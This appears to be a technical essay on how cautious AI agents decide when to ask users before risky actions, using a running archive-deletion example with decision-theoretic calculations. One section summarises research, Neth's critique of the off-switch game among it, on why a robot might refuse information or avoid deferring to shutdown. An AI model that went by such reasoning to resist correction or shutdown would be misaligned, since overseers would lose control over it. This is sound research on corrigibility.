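An action's maximum regret is the largest value of *Z*<sub>a</sub>(θ) under any hypothesis on the agent's list, however improbable. An agent following the minimax-regret rule chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret.

| | Delete the archive | Leave the archive |
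|---|---|---|
| Average regret | 0.0999 | 0.9999 |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 1 |
| 95% CVaR | 2.0 | 1 |
| Maximum regret | 999 | 1 |

The worst 5% of deletions consist of the 0.01% in which the archive is irreplaceable and another 4.99% in which nothing goes wrong. The 95% VaR is therefore 0, and an agent that minimises it deletes the archive. The 95% CVaR is 0.0001 × 999 / 0.05, or about 2, so an agent that minimises CVaR leaves the archive alone. An agent that follows minimax regret also leaves it alone.

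The choice of level matters a lot. The VaR of deleting stays at 0 until the level passes 99.99%, then jumps to 999. Its CVaR rises gradually, and leaving the archive is the better choice by CVaR at any level above about 90%.

Leaving every archive alone forgoes 0.9 per user on average, so a cautious agent still has reason to ask. At the 95% level, it deletes only if the probability of the catastrophic hypothesis is below about 0.00005. One reassuring answer lowers the probability to 0.000025 and the CVaR of deleting to 0.5, so the agent deletes. After a warning, it leaves the archive alone, with a CVaR of 1. Asking therefore lowers CVaR from 1 to an average of 0.6 across the two answers. This improvement of 0.4 is eighty times the query cost, whereas the ordinary one-step value of the question is zero.

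Minimax regret works poorly when the user's answers can be wrong. However many times the user says that the archive can be deleted, it might still be irreplaceable, so the maximum regret of deleting it stays at 999. The agent can avoid this by averaging over the user's mistakes under each hypothesis and taking the worst case only over the hypotheses. Suppose it asks fifteen questions and deletes the archive unless six or more answers are warnings. Its average regret is 0.11 if the archive is irreplaceable and 0.06 if the user does not need it. Even after adding 0.075 for the questions, both figures are well below the regret of 1 from keeping an unneeded archive.

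### Asking where the current policy could do worst

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used VaR to decide where a robot should ask for help. Their algorithm, ActiveVaR, starts from a few demonstrations of a task and repeats these steps:

1. Sample reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and find the best policy for the most probable one.
2. In each situation, calculate the policy's regret under every sampled reward function and take the 95% VaR.
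3. Ask the person what to do in the situation with the highest VaR, and add the answer to the demonstrations.
4. Sample again, and stop if the highest VaR is now below a tolerance ε.

In one example from the ActiveVaR paper, the robot doesn't know how good or bad each colour of cell on a grid is. A rival method, which asks where the best action is most uncertain, uses its second question next to a blue cell. The robot has to cross that cell anyway, so not knowing its value causes no regret. ActiveVaR instead asks next to a yellow cell that the robot could avoid.

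On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR needed fewer questions than the rival method. In another version, the robot shows the person a sequence of moves and the person marks the good and bad parts. A method based on information gain learned more from each sequence, but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. In a grid with barriers, a robot asking at random needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as one using ActiveVaR to bring its worst-case loss below 0.01. Brown and colleagues also used ActiveVaR in a driving simulator, where it chose questions about rarer situations as the demonstrations accumulated, and to teach a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a table. Over 100 trials of the table task, the 95% VaR was a reliable upper bound on the largest placement error.

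The designer sets the stopping condition through a tolerance that has a clear meaning. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the best achievable payoff, so that a tolerance of 5% means a policy within 5% of the best, with high confidence. This doesn't work for an irreplaceable archive, where the best achievable payoff is 0.

ActiveVaR would ask about the archive once, because it checks the tolerance only after an answer. A warning would raise the probability of the catastrophic hypothesis to 0.0004, far below 5%, so the VaR would still be 0 and the agent would delete. The grid experiments used randomly generated reward weights that included no rare disaster, so this weakness could not show up in them. Setting the VaR level above 99.99% would help only if the agent drew tens of thousands of samples. The CVaR estimate also depends on the sample. With 100 ordinary draws, the estimated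 CVaR of deleting is 0 about 99% of the time and at least 200 otherwise, although the true value is 2.

### Cautious plans with ordinary questions

An agent can also act cautiously while still choosing its questions by information gain. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method of Mindermann and colleagues, in which a designer compares candidate reward functions, by having the designer answer each question separately for several environments. In simulations, the agent found the true reward function after one to six questions, depending on how Liampas grouped the environments, though the designer still had to give 10 to 30 answers in total. The original method, in a single environment, came close after about 50 questions but never found it completely.

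While it is learning, the agent plans its route with a penalty for uncertain rewards. Liampas tried two kinds of penalty: using the worst reward among 10 or 100 samples, and subtracting the variance of the sampled rewards from their average. Subtracting the variance once worked best. When he introduced new features in each group of environments, this roughly halved the variance of the agent's rewards while the agent was still very uncertain. But the agent also earned much less reward in the early stages, when it preferred to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and notes that an extreme penalty could make the agent prefer a certain harm to an uncertain benefit.

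Both weaknesses appear in the archive example. Taking the worst of 100 samples will usually miss the catastrophic hypothesis. Subtracting the variance protects the archive, because the payoff from deleting has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of about 100. But if deletion instead had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of gaining 1,001 and otherwise gained 1, the variance would be the same, and the agent would refuse an action that could not do harm.

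### Asking permission for side effects

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) forbid the agent to change anything unless it knows the user allows the change. In their example, a robot must turn off a switch as quickly as it can. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the others involve moving boxes that may hold something fragile or opening a door. The robot may interrupt the user once, to ask about at most *k* of these features.

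The robot first works out which features could matter. It ignores a box that would not be in the way of the best route under any set of permissions. For a query *q* and a set *C* of features that the user really does allow it to change, let *u*(*q*, *C*) be the value of the best permitted route after the answer. The maximum regret of the query is

$$\mathrm{MR}(q)=\max_{q',\,C}\big[u(q',C)-u(q,C)\big],$$

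which measures how much better some other query *q*′ could have turned out. The robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret. The worst case here is a slow route, since the ban on unapproved changes has already protected the carpet.

Across 1,500 random layouts with ten carpets, the algorithm matched an exhaustive search wherever the researchers ran one. Its lead over a greedy rule was largest when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets. When the researchers gave each carpet a probability of being free to walk on and measured average regret, the minimax queries still beat the greedy ones, except when that probability was very high or very low. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), considers an agent that knows of no safe route. The agent asks about as few side effects as possible until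 it finds a safe route or can prove that none exists.

This protection depends on the user's answers being correct, as Zhang and colleagues assume they are. An office agent that obeyed one answer from its user would delete 20 of every 100 irreplaceable archives and keep 20 of every 100 unneeded ones. It would average 0.775 per user, compared with 0.9 for deleting without asking.

### Worst cases over what people value

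Since 2025, researchers have applied worst-case scores to choices with several competing aims. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) help doctors plan internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A doctor sets targets, such as covering more than 95% of the tumour, and hard limits, such as a bladder dose below 601 centigrays. The system generates many plans that suit the preferences it estimates to be likely. It then chooses a few to show the doctor so that at least one is as close as possible to the best available plan, whatever the right trade-off between the aims is. This choice does not depend on how probable each trade-off is. The hard limits separately guard against plans that would be dangerous under any trade-off.

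An agent can have a small maximum regret without having learned what people want. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about policies for allocating donor hearts. A bound on regret for one set of policies generally doesn't carry over to another, so the method learns each stakeholder's preferences directly and can reuse them when the options change. Suppose the office agent could make a safe copy of the archive for 0.01 before deleting the original. Its maximum regret would be 0.01, so it wouldn't need to ask. When the space for copies ran out, it would know no more about the user's archives than it did at the start.

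The user may also be cautious, which affects what their answers mean. *Cumulative prospect theory* describes people who, among other things, give small probabilities too much weight. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), an agent that assumed users maximise average payoff did best with simulated users who did so. With users who followed prospect theory, it did much worse than an agent that modelled their attitude to risk, probably because it mistook their caution for a different set of values. An office agent could make the same mistake if a nervous user told it to keep everything. It might conclude that the loss is enormous and then apply CVaR, counting the same caution twice.

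### What caution does to the value of an answer

Economists have studied whether more cautious agents value information more at least since Gould's *Risk, Stochastic Preference and the Value of Information* (1974). Hilton's *The Determinants of Information Value* (1981) concluded that attributes of the decision-maker have no consistent directional effect on it. Eeckhoudt and Godfroid's *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* (2000) examines the question for choices between two actions, such as deleting an archive or leaving it.

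The archive example shows how caution can work in either direction. An agent that dislikes risk gives large losses more than proportional weight. The table shows the value of a single answer from a user who is right 80% of the time when the loss of 999 is multiplied by increasing weights.

| Weight on the loss | Default action | Value of perfect information | Value of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
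| 1 | delete | 0.10 | 0 |
| 5 | delete | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | delete | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 20 | leave | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 50 | leave | 1.00 | 0 |

At first, added weight makes a warning more likely to change the agent's decision, so the answer becomes more valuable. Once the weight exceeds 10, the agent leaves the archive alone by default, and a question can help only if the answer leads it to delete the archive. At a weight of 50, even a reassuring answer would not change its decision, so a single question has no one-step value. In this example, judging by CVaR at the 95% level is equivalent to using a weight of 20. At the 99% level the equivalent weight is 100, and the one-step value is misleadingly zero again.

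A cautious criterion is also a poor substitute for planning several questions ahead. Suppose the agent judges each next question by its effect on the 95% CVaR and stops when no single question is worth asking. It leaves the archive alone as soon as warnings outnumber reassurances, and deletes it once reassurances outnumber warnings by two. This saves about 95 out of 100 irreplaceable archives but leaves 24% of unneeded archives in place, for an average payoff of 0.75. The multi-step plan that maximises the average payoff saves 94 out of 100, with a payoff of 0.98. A designer who wanted to save the one extra archive in 100 would do better to give the loss more weight and still plan several questions ahead.

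### Refusing free information

Those calculations measure CVaR after each answer. Measuring it before the answer gives a very different result. Suppose the agent plans to ask one free question and delete only if the user says it is safe. This plan has a 0.002% chance of losing an irreplaceable archive and a 20% chance of forgoing a gain of 1 because of a mistaken warning. The worst 5% of cases therefore include every lost archive, and in the rest of that 5% the agent forgoes 1. The average regret across the 5% is 1.4, while leaving the archive alone without asking has a CVaR of 1. An agent that measures its risk in advance would therefore refuse the question even though it is free.

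The two results differ because the worst 5% contains different users. After a reassuring answer, the agent considers only users who gave that answer, and nothing goes wrong for most of the worst 5% of them. Before the answer, users who would give mistaken warnings take the place of those for whom nothing goes wrong. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) calls the difference a sample-risk premium. In its example, two actions each have a CVaR of 1, but a policy that ends up with one or the other by chance has a CVaR of 1.25. Enough evidence can outweigh the premium. The office agent would refuse any fixed number of free questions up to six but accept seven, which lower its CVaR to about 0.73.

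This contradicts the earlier rule that free information never makes an agent worse off on average, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions for Good's theorem, including dynamic consistency, which means that the agent still wants to follow its plan when the time comes. The CVaR agent is not dynamically consistent. Before asking the question, it would rather leave the archive alone whatever the user says, but it knows that a reassuring answer would lead it to delete it.

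In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) uses failures of this kind to criticise a hopeful result about switching off AI systems. In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, a robot can act, do nothing, or propose its action and let a human decide. If the human always approves good actions and rejects bad ones, a robot that is unsure what the human wants does best by deferring. Suppose a robot can book a hotel for Alice, and her payoff from the booking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5, because she would reject the booking the 10% of the time she dislikes it.

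Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes or works with ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. It might also doubt that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is NP-hard, and he argues that even a small chance of getting it wrong can sometimes make it rational to refuse free information.

His other reason is that Alice may say the wrong thing, which matters even for a robot that maximises its average payoff and updates perfectly. If she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better than deferring. Her answer would still be useful to the robot, but deferring also obliges it to obey. Similarly, even if asking is free, the archive agent does better by obeying the answer than by deleting at once only if the user is wrong less than about 9% of the time.

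One objection is that designers could avoid building agents with unusual attitudes to risk. Neth replies that many people are cautious in these ways and may want their assistants to be cautious too. Another objection is that a robot is right to ignore a human who is probably mistaken. Neth grants this if the robot's starting beliefs are reasonable, but those beliefs are presumably as hard to specify correctly as the reward function, and the off-switch game was meant to make such precision unnecessary. A third objection is that failures would be rare. He answers that a single failure may be irreversible, and that misleading answers are common.

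Work on related models supports part of his case. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), a robot sometimes avoids being switched off even by a perfectly rational human, because the human knows less than the robot does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that the robot stays under supervision if the human is rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot's representing its uncertainty about what the human wants is necessary for this but may not be sufficient.

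Benavoli and colleagues no longer rely on the value of information for shutdown itself. They give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over any gain from the robot's task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses the same kind of ranking, placing obedience and access to the off switch above the task, and claims that this works even with imperfect humans. It also acknowledges that an agent can be responsive to human control without producing good outcomes. Such a ranking is a sensible answer to Neth when the instruction is to stop. It is less useful for deciding how many questions to ask about an archive, because an agent bound to obey the first answer would also obey a mistaken permission.

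### Questions about absurd hypotheses

Critics often complain that worst-case scores make an agent ask about things no sensible person would worry about, and for minimax regret the complaint is fair. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that deleting the archive will lead to a lawsuit costing 1,000,000. The expected loss is 0.000001, so even a perfectly reliable answer at 0.005 would cost 5,000 times what it is worth. The minimax agent would still refuse to delete until it had ruled out the lawsuit. If it had to rule out 200 such possibilities one at a time, the questions would use up the whole gain from deleting.

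Considering more catastrophic hypotheses does not reliably make the agent more careful. Suppose someone adds a one-in-a-billion hypothesis that *leaving* the archive will corrupt a database worth 5,000. The maximum regret is now about 5,000 for leaving the archive and 999 for deleting it, so the agent deletes the archive it had been protecting, without asking anyone.

CVaR limits the influence of such stories. An equivalent definition is

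$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a)=\max_{b'}\sum_\theta b'(\theta)\,Z_a(\theta)\quad\text{with}\quad b'(\theta)\le\frac{b(\theta)}{1-\alpha},$$

where *b*′ can be any set of probabilities that adds up to 1 and respects the limit. At the 95% level, the agent imagines an opponent who may make any hypothesis up to 20 times as probable as the agent believes. (Worst-case planning over a set of plausible models, in the section on keeping dangerous hypotheses, generalises this idea.) The opponent can raise the irreplaceable archive's probability to 0.002, which is enough to reverse the default action. Even at 20 times its probability, the lawsuit adds only 0.00002 to the CVaR of deleting, and the database story adds 0.0001 to that of leaving.

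The agent can also use this bound to filter questions quickly. It multiplies a hypothesis's probability by the loss and by 20, and skips the question if the result is less than the query cost. The result is about 2 for the archive and 0.00002 for the lawsuit. Zhang and colleagues' relevance test also discards any question that could not change the agent's plan.

Neither filter helps when the imagined loss grows faster than its probability shrinks. If the lawsuit cost a quadrillion and had a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening, its expected loss would be 1,000, and an agent that maximised its average payoff would focus on it just as much as a cautious agent would.

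## How the stakes set the bar for ending inquiry

Multiplying a hypothesis's probability by its loss can do more than filter out absurd questions. It can also tell an agent when it has certainly asked enough. If deleting the archive is the favoured action, the product is the value of perfect information, the ceiling on what any questions can be worth. The agent can therefore stop asking and delete as soon as

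$$p\times L < c,$$

where *p* is the current probability that the archive is irreplaceable, *L* is the loss from deleting it in that case, and *c* is the query cost.

In the archive example, the product starts at 0.0999. After two reassuring answers it falls to 0.0062, still above the query cost of 0.005. After a third it falls to 0.0016, so the agent can stop. If some answers are warnings, the agent can stop once reassurances outnumber warnings by three.

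### A loss a thousand times larger

Now suppose that losing the archive would cost 999,000, with the same probability of 0.0001. Deleting has an expected payoff of about −99, so the agent leaves the archive alone by default. A lead of four reassurances lowers the probability to 0.0000004, below the new action threshold of one in a million, so deleting becomes better than leaving. But the expected loss from deleting is still 0.39, or 78 times the query cost. The agent does not meet the stopping rule until its lead reaches eight.

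| Loss | Default action | Lead needed before deleting beats leaving | Lead needed to meet the rule | Average questions to reach that lead if the archive is not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | delete | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 9,990 | delete, barely | 0 | 4 | 6.7 |
| 99,900 | leave | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 999,000 | leave | 4 | 8 | 13.3 |

With a likelihood ratio of *r* for each answer, the lead needed to meet the rule is approximately

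$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\log(pL/c)}{\log r}.$$

The evidence needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the loss. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds log 10 / log 4, or about 1.7, reassurances, and a thousandfold increase adds five. For users who don't need their archives, those five mean about eight more questions each, a burden of 0.04 units, which is small compared with the loss of 999,000 that the questions help protect against.

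### Wald's test

Statisticians met the same stopping problem during the Second World War. According to *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, a decision problem that Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis worked on as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group led Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. Wald published the resulting method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

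The test decides between two hypotheses. After each observation, the statistician multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations so far. If the product falls to a lower boundary *A*, she stops and accepts the first hypothesis. If it rises to an upper boundary *B*, she stops and accepts the second. Otherwise, she takes another observation.

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, works out the error rates for the case where every observation either multiplies the product by a fixed number or divides it by that number. Answers about the archive fit this case, with 4 as the number. The chance of keeping an archive that the user doesn't need is

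$$\frac{1-A}{B-A},$$

and the chance of deleting an irreplaceable one is

$$\frac{A(B-1)}{B-A}.$$

The best plan for the archive is to delete it once reassurances outnumber warnings by two and to keep it once warnings outnumber reassurances by ten, so *A* is 1/16 and *B* is 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million. By the formulas, this plan deletes 6.25% of irreplaceable archives and needlessly keeps fewer than one in a million of the others.

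The notes also use Wald's identity to find the average number of observations. If the user doesn't need the archive, each answer increases the lead of reassurances by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so reaching a lead of two takes an average of 2/0.6, or about 3.3, questions.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low as these needs fewer observations on average. This holds whichever hypothesis is true, so even a test that needs more observations under one hypothesis can't need fewer on average under the other. An agent that fixed the number of questions in advance would need 25 to match both error rates of the archive plan, which needs at most about 15 on average.

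Wald's test does not specify where the boundaries should be. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, derived the best policy from the cost of a wrong action and the cost of sampling, and gave explicit solutions for two actions when each observation costs the same. In the Bayesian form of the test, the agent multiplies its starting odds by the likelihood ratios and stops when the resulting probability reaches a threshold set by the losses and the query cost. The agent's starting belief affects only how much evidence it needs to reach a threshold.

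Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, emphasise that certain sets of beliefs in these problems are convex. With two hypotheses, the probabilities at which the agent should stop and delete therefore form one unbroken range, and so do those at which it should stop and leave. For the archive, the range for deleting lies below about 0.000011 and the range for leaving lies above about 0.99.

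The lower boundary is easy to derive. Extending the lead by one reassurance takes 1/0.6, or 1.67, questions on average and removes three quarters of the remaining expected loss. This is worth doing only while the expected loss is more than about 2.2 times the query cost. For a user who answers correctly with probability *q*, the agent should delete once

$$p\times L < \frac{q}{(2q-1)^2}\,c.$$

If the user is always right, this becomes the simple rule. If the user is right 80% of the time, the simple rule makes the agent ask for one more reassurance than it needs, which reduces its average payoff by less than 0.004. An agent can safely stop asking once it meets the simple rule, but stopping earlier can also be right.

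When deciding whether to ask another question, the agent should ignore what it has already lost by asking. The lecture notes point out that this loss can't be recovered, so another observation may be worth making even after a long run. If the archive agent hears five warnings and five reassurances, it has lost 0.05 on questions and its beliefs are back where they started, so it should ask an eleventh time.

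### When the same person keeps making the same mistake

All these calculations assume that the user's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that, if the archive is irreplaceable, there is a 10% chance that the user has forgotten this and answers every question as if it were not. Repeating the question does nothing to expose such a mistake. With a lead of *n* reassurances, the odds that the archive is irreplaceable are

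$$\frac{0.9\times 4^{-n}+0.1}{9{,}999}.$$

Each reassurance shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the probability can't fall below about 0.00001, twice the 0.000005 that the simple rule requires.

An agent that used the simple rule as its only reason to stop would keep asking this user forever. With a loss of 999, it should instead stop asking because further answers have become worthless. The probability is still well below the action threshold, so the agent should delete the archive and accept a remaining expected loss of about 0.01, unless it can consult a better source.

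With a loss of 999,000, the same user can never justify deletion, because the probability stays ten times higher than the action threshold of one in a million. An agent that wrongly assumed independent mistakes would delete after a lead of eight, because it would estimate the expected loss at 0.0015. The actual expected loss would be about 10, ten times the possible gain.

In general, if a person has a chance *s* of missing the danger however often the agent asks, their reassurances can divide the odds of danger by at most 1/*s*. To lower the odds further, the agent needs evidence that can be right when that person is wrong. It could open the archive and read the files, or ask a colleague. A colleague who relied on the same outdated inventory would add nothing, but if the colleague's mistakes have different causes, two reassurances, each right 80% of the time, would bring the probability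 of danger below one in a million.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science used a different argument to conclude that the stakes set the standard of evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

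Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question in that form. He also quoted a statistics textbook of the time, which admitted that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels, such as 1% and 5%. An agent that always stops at 99% confidence follows a similar convention. (The section on keeping dangerous hypotheses covers cutoffs with formal guarantees.)

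Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses, and let others decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The same evidence might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children, so declaring the batch either safe or unsafe would be wrong for one of these purposes.

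An office agent has the same problem if it records "the user does not need this archive" as a settled fact. If the probability that the user needs the archive is 0.0001, the note is a good enough basis for moving it to remote storage, where a mistake means a loss of 2. But if the agent later relies on this note to delete the archive, it has used a conclusion from a low-stakes decision in a high-stakes one. It should store the probability and weigh it against the stakes of each decision.

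Rudner had anticipated this proposal and replied that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that it is not scientists' job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists run "inductive risk", Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, long before they announce a conclusion. They may choose an unreliable method, accept a faulty measurement, or interpret their data using a false assumption. People who later use the result never see most of these choices, so they can't weigh the consequences themselves.

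One of her examples is the significance level in animal studies of whether dioxin causes cancer. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, can reduce both kinds of error.

The archive agent faces this trade-off if it must ask exactly seven questions. If it keeps the archive only when at least five answers are warnings, it loses 15% of irreplaceable archives and needlessly keeps 0.5% of the others. Lowering the cutoff to four makes both figures about 3%. With a loss of 999, five is the better cutoff. With a loss of 999,000, two warnings should be enough to keep the archive, although this also keeps 42% of the archives nobody needs.

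Jeffrey is right about what the agent should remember, but Douglas is more convincing about where the risk lies. When reassuring answers outnumber the others by eight, an agent that assumes independent mistakes reports a probability of 0.0000000015, while one that allows for a forgetful user reports 0.00001. Someone who sees only the first number cannot tell that the choice of model made it thousands of times smaller. When the possible loss is large, the designer should examine the model of the user's mistakes more closely as well as require more answers.

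### Do higher stakes mean that people know less?

A related debate is about whether stakes affect knowledge itself. *Pragmatic Encroachment* (Lloyd, 2026) describes a host who makes peanut butter sandwiches and similar-looking nut-free ones, and puts them in the fridge in a known order. Ordinarily, people would say that the host knows which is which. When a guest turns out to have a severe peanut allergy, it becomes less clear that the host knows, although the evidence is the same.

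Supporters of "pragmatic encroachment" hold that practical circumstances alone can make the difference between knowing and not knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives a pair of cases from Jason Stanley, in which Hannah remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If nothing depends on the bank being open tomorrow, she says she knows it will be. If she has a bill to pay and little in her account, she says she doesn't know. The encyclopedia also reports Michael Blome-Tillmann's objection that, on this view, someone could know something only until it became important.

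Experiments on stakes and knowledge have produced different results depending on what participants are asked. Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, gave high- and low-stakes bank cases to 4,504 people in 15 countries and found no effect of stakes on whether participants thought the person in the case knew. But Francis and Beaman (2023) explain in *The role of confidence in knowledge ascriptions* that studies have reliably found an effect when participants are asked how much evidence someone should gather before they know. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* used both kinds of question across 17 populations and found the same difference.

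The matter isn't settled. In *The Stakes Effect*, Shurakov (2025) found that more people withdraw a claim to knowledge after the stakes rise, both for themselves and for others.

An agent can decide whether to ask without resolving the debate. The size of the possible loss changes how many answers it needs, but its probability that the archive is irreplaceable stays at 0.0001. *Pragmatic Encroachment and Epistemic Value* takes a position close to this, that practical factors can matter to inquiry but not to the evaluation of what someone knows. The agent's approach also fits the most consistent experimental finding, that people want more evidence gathered when more is at stake.

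### When the numbers are guesses

The stopping rule requires a probability and a loss, and for rare disasters both are usually guesses. Jeffrey reported that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought there were often no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses, and he considered numerical utilities even harder to justify. He also noted that a choice between two actions requires only ratios of differences in utility. The archive agent only needs to compare the expected loss with the query cost.

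The required evidence grows only logarithmically with the loss, so a large overestimate of the loss does limited harm. An agent that overestimates the loss tenfold asks about three more questions on average, and its payoff falls by 0.011. Underestimating the loss tenfold does more harm, because the agent deletes at once and forgoes the whole net gain of 0.077 from asking. Overestimating it by a factor of a million would lead to about twenty questions, which would only cancel the benefit of asking.

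This is a good argument for guessing high only if the user's mistakes are independent. With the forgetful user, an agent that overestimates the loss a thousandfold will never delete the archive, whatever the user says. It then forgoes almost the entire gain of 1 and still incurs the cost of the questions.

Minimax rules pick the option with the least bad worst case, so they don't require probability estimates. Jeffrey called Wald's version "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what each person fears. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes sensible, but said nobody had explained when.

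### When every action might be a disaster

Almost any action is catastrophic under some hypothesis. Suppose the agent can think of a hundred reasons why deleting the archive might be disastrous, each with an expected loss of 0.001. If asking a question carries a loss of 0.005, no single reason justifies asking, so an agent that weighs them one by one will ask nothing. Together they have an expected loss of 0.1, about the same as in the original example. The agent has to apply the stopping rule to the sum, and it can look for one question that covers many of the reasons, such as whether there is any reason to keep the archive. However, a user who has never heard of a legal hold will not mention it, so a broad question cannot remove all of the risk.

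With a thousand such reasons, the total would exceed the gain from deleting, and the agent would leave the archive alone. Jeffrey showed how easily such reasoning can justify almost anything. He calculated that if knowledge is worth 1,000 and a failed inquiry wastes 1 unit of effort, inquiry is rational even when the chance of success is only 0.001. He noted that Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies faith, has the same structure.

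An agent that imagines disasters for only one of its options will be biased against that option. It should look equally hard for ways leaving the archive could go wrong, and give a hypothesis more weight when some evidence supports it, such as a court case involving the same department.

### Questions that wear people out

An agent that averages 3.3 questions per archive and deletes twenty archives a day would ask about 67 questions a day. The explicit solution of Blackwell and colleagues assumes the same penalty for each observation, but the user is likely to find the 67th question more annoying than the first and may answer it less carefully.

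If tiredness reduces the user's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the net gain from asking about an archive falls from 0.077 to about 0.008. A series of trivial questions about file formats could tire the user this much, reducing the value of one important question by about 0.07, fourteen times the nominal query cost. The agent should include this loss in the query cost of the trivial questions.

Careless answers also tend to be wrong in the same way. A user who has approved dozens of harmless requests may start approving everything. If there is a 50% chance that the user is approving everything, even unlimited approvals can at most halve the odds on the catastrophic hypothesis.

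These are good reasons to save questions for decisions with a high expected loss, and to prefer a reversible action or a check that doesn't involve the user. They are weaker reasons to skip the question about the archive, because a user who hasn't been worn down by trivial questions can still answer it well.

### If the loss has no bound

Logarithmic growth is little help if the loss is infinite. Any positive probability of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain, and fallible answers never reduce a probability to zero, so the agent could never justify acting. If leaving the archive also had some chance of infinite loss, the agent could not rank the two actions by expected payoff. The same problem can arise when every loss is finite. Suppose each hypothesis on an endless list is half as probable as the one before but has twice the loss. Each then adds the same amount to the expected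 loss, so the total is infinite, and it remains infinite after an answer that divides all the probabilities by 4. The designer has to set a maximum loss or ignore hypotheses below some probability, and either limit is partly arbitrary. The exact choice matters less for a maximum loss, because raising it a thousandfold requires only about five more reassurances if the agent has sources whose mistakes are independent.

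## Keeping a dangerous hypothesis until evidence removes it

An agent that has to ignore hypotheses below some probability can still guard against every hypothesis above that limit. Several researchers have designed agents that hold back or ask for help as long as a dangerous hypothesis stays above the limit, without calculating what the next answer is worth. The safety of such an agent depends on where the designer sets the limit. To be useful, the agent also needs evidence that can eventually push false hypotheses below that limit.

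### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. The agent has a list of world-models, each a complete account of how the world responds to its actions and what rewards follow, and it updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At every step, the agent:

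1. ranks the world-models by their current probability;
2. takes models from the top until their total probability exceeds β;
3. finds the worst result each possible policy could have under any of these models, and follows the policy whose worst result is best.

In symbols, the agent follows

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi},$$

where $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models from step 2 and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true. The imaginary opponent behind CVaR can raise a hypothesis's probability only up to a limit. Cohen and Hutter's can make any model in the set certain, but can't touch the models outside it.

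In the archive example, the harmless hypothesis has a probability of 0.9999. With β = 0.95, that hypothesis alone completes the set, so the agent drops the catastrophic hypothesis and deletes the archive. This "95% pessimistic" agent is no more cautious here than one that treats its best guess as fact. The catastrophic hypothesis stays in the set only if β is at least 0.9999. The worst result of deleting is then a loss of 999, so the agent leaves the archive alone.

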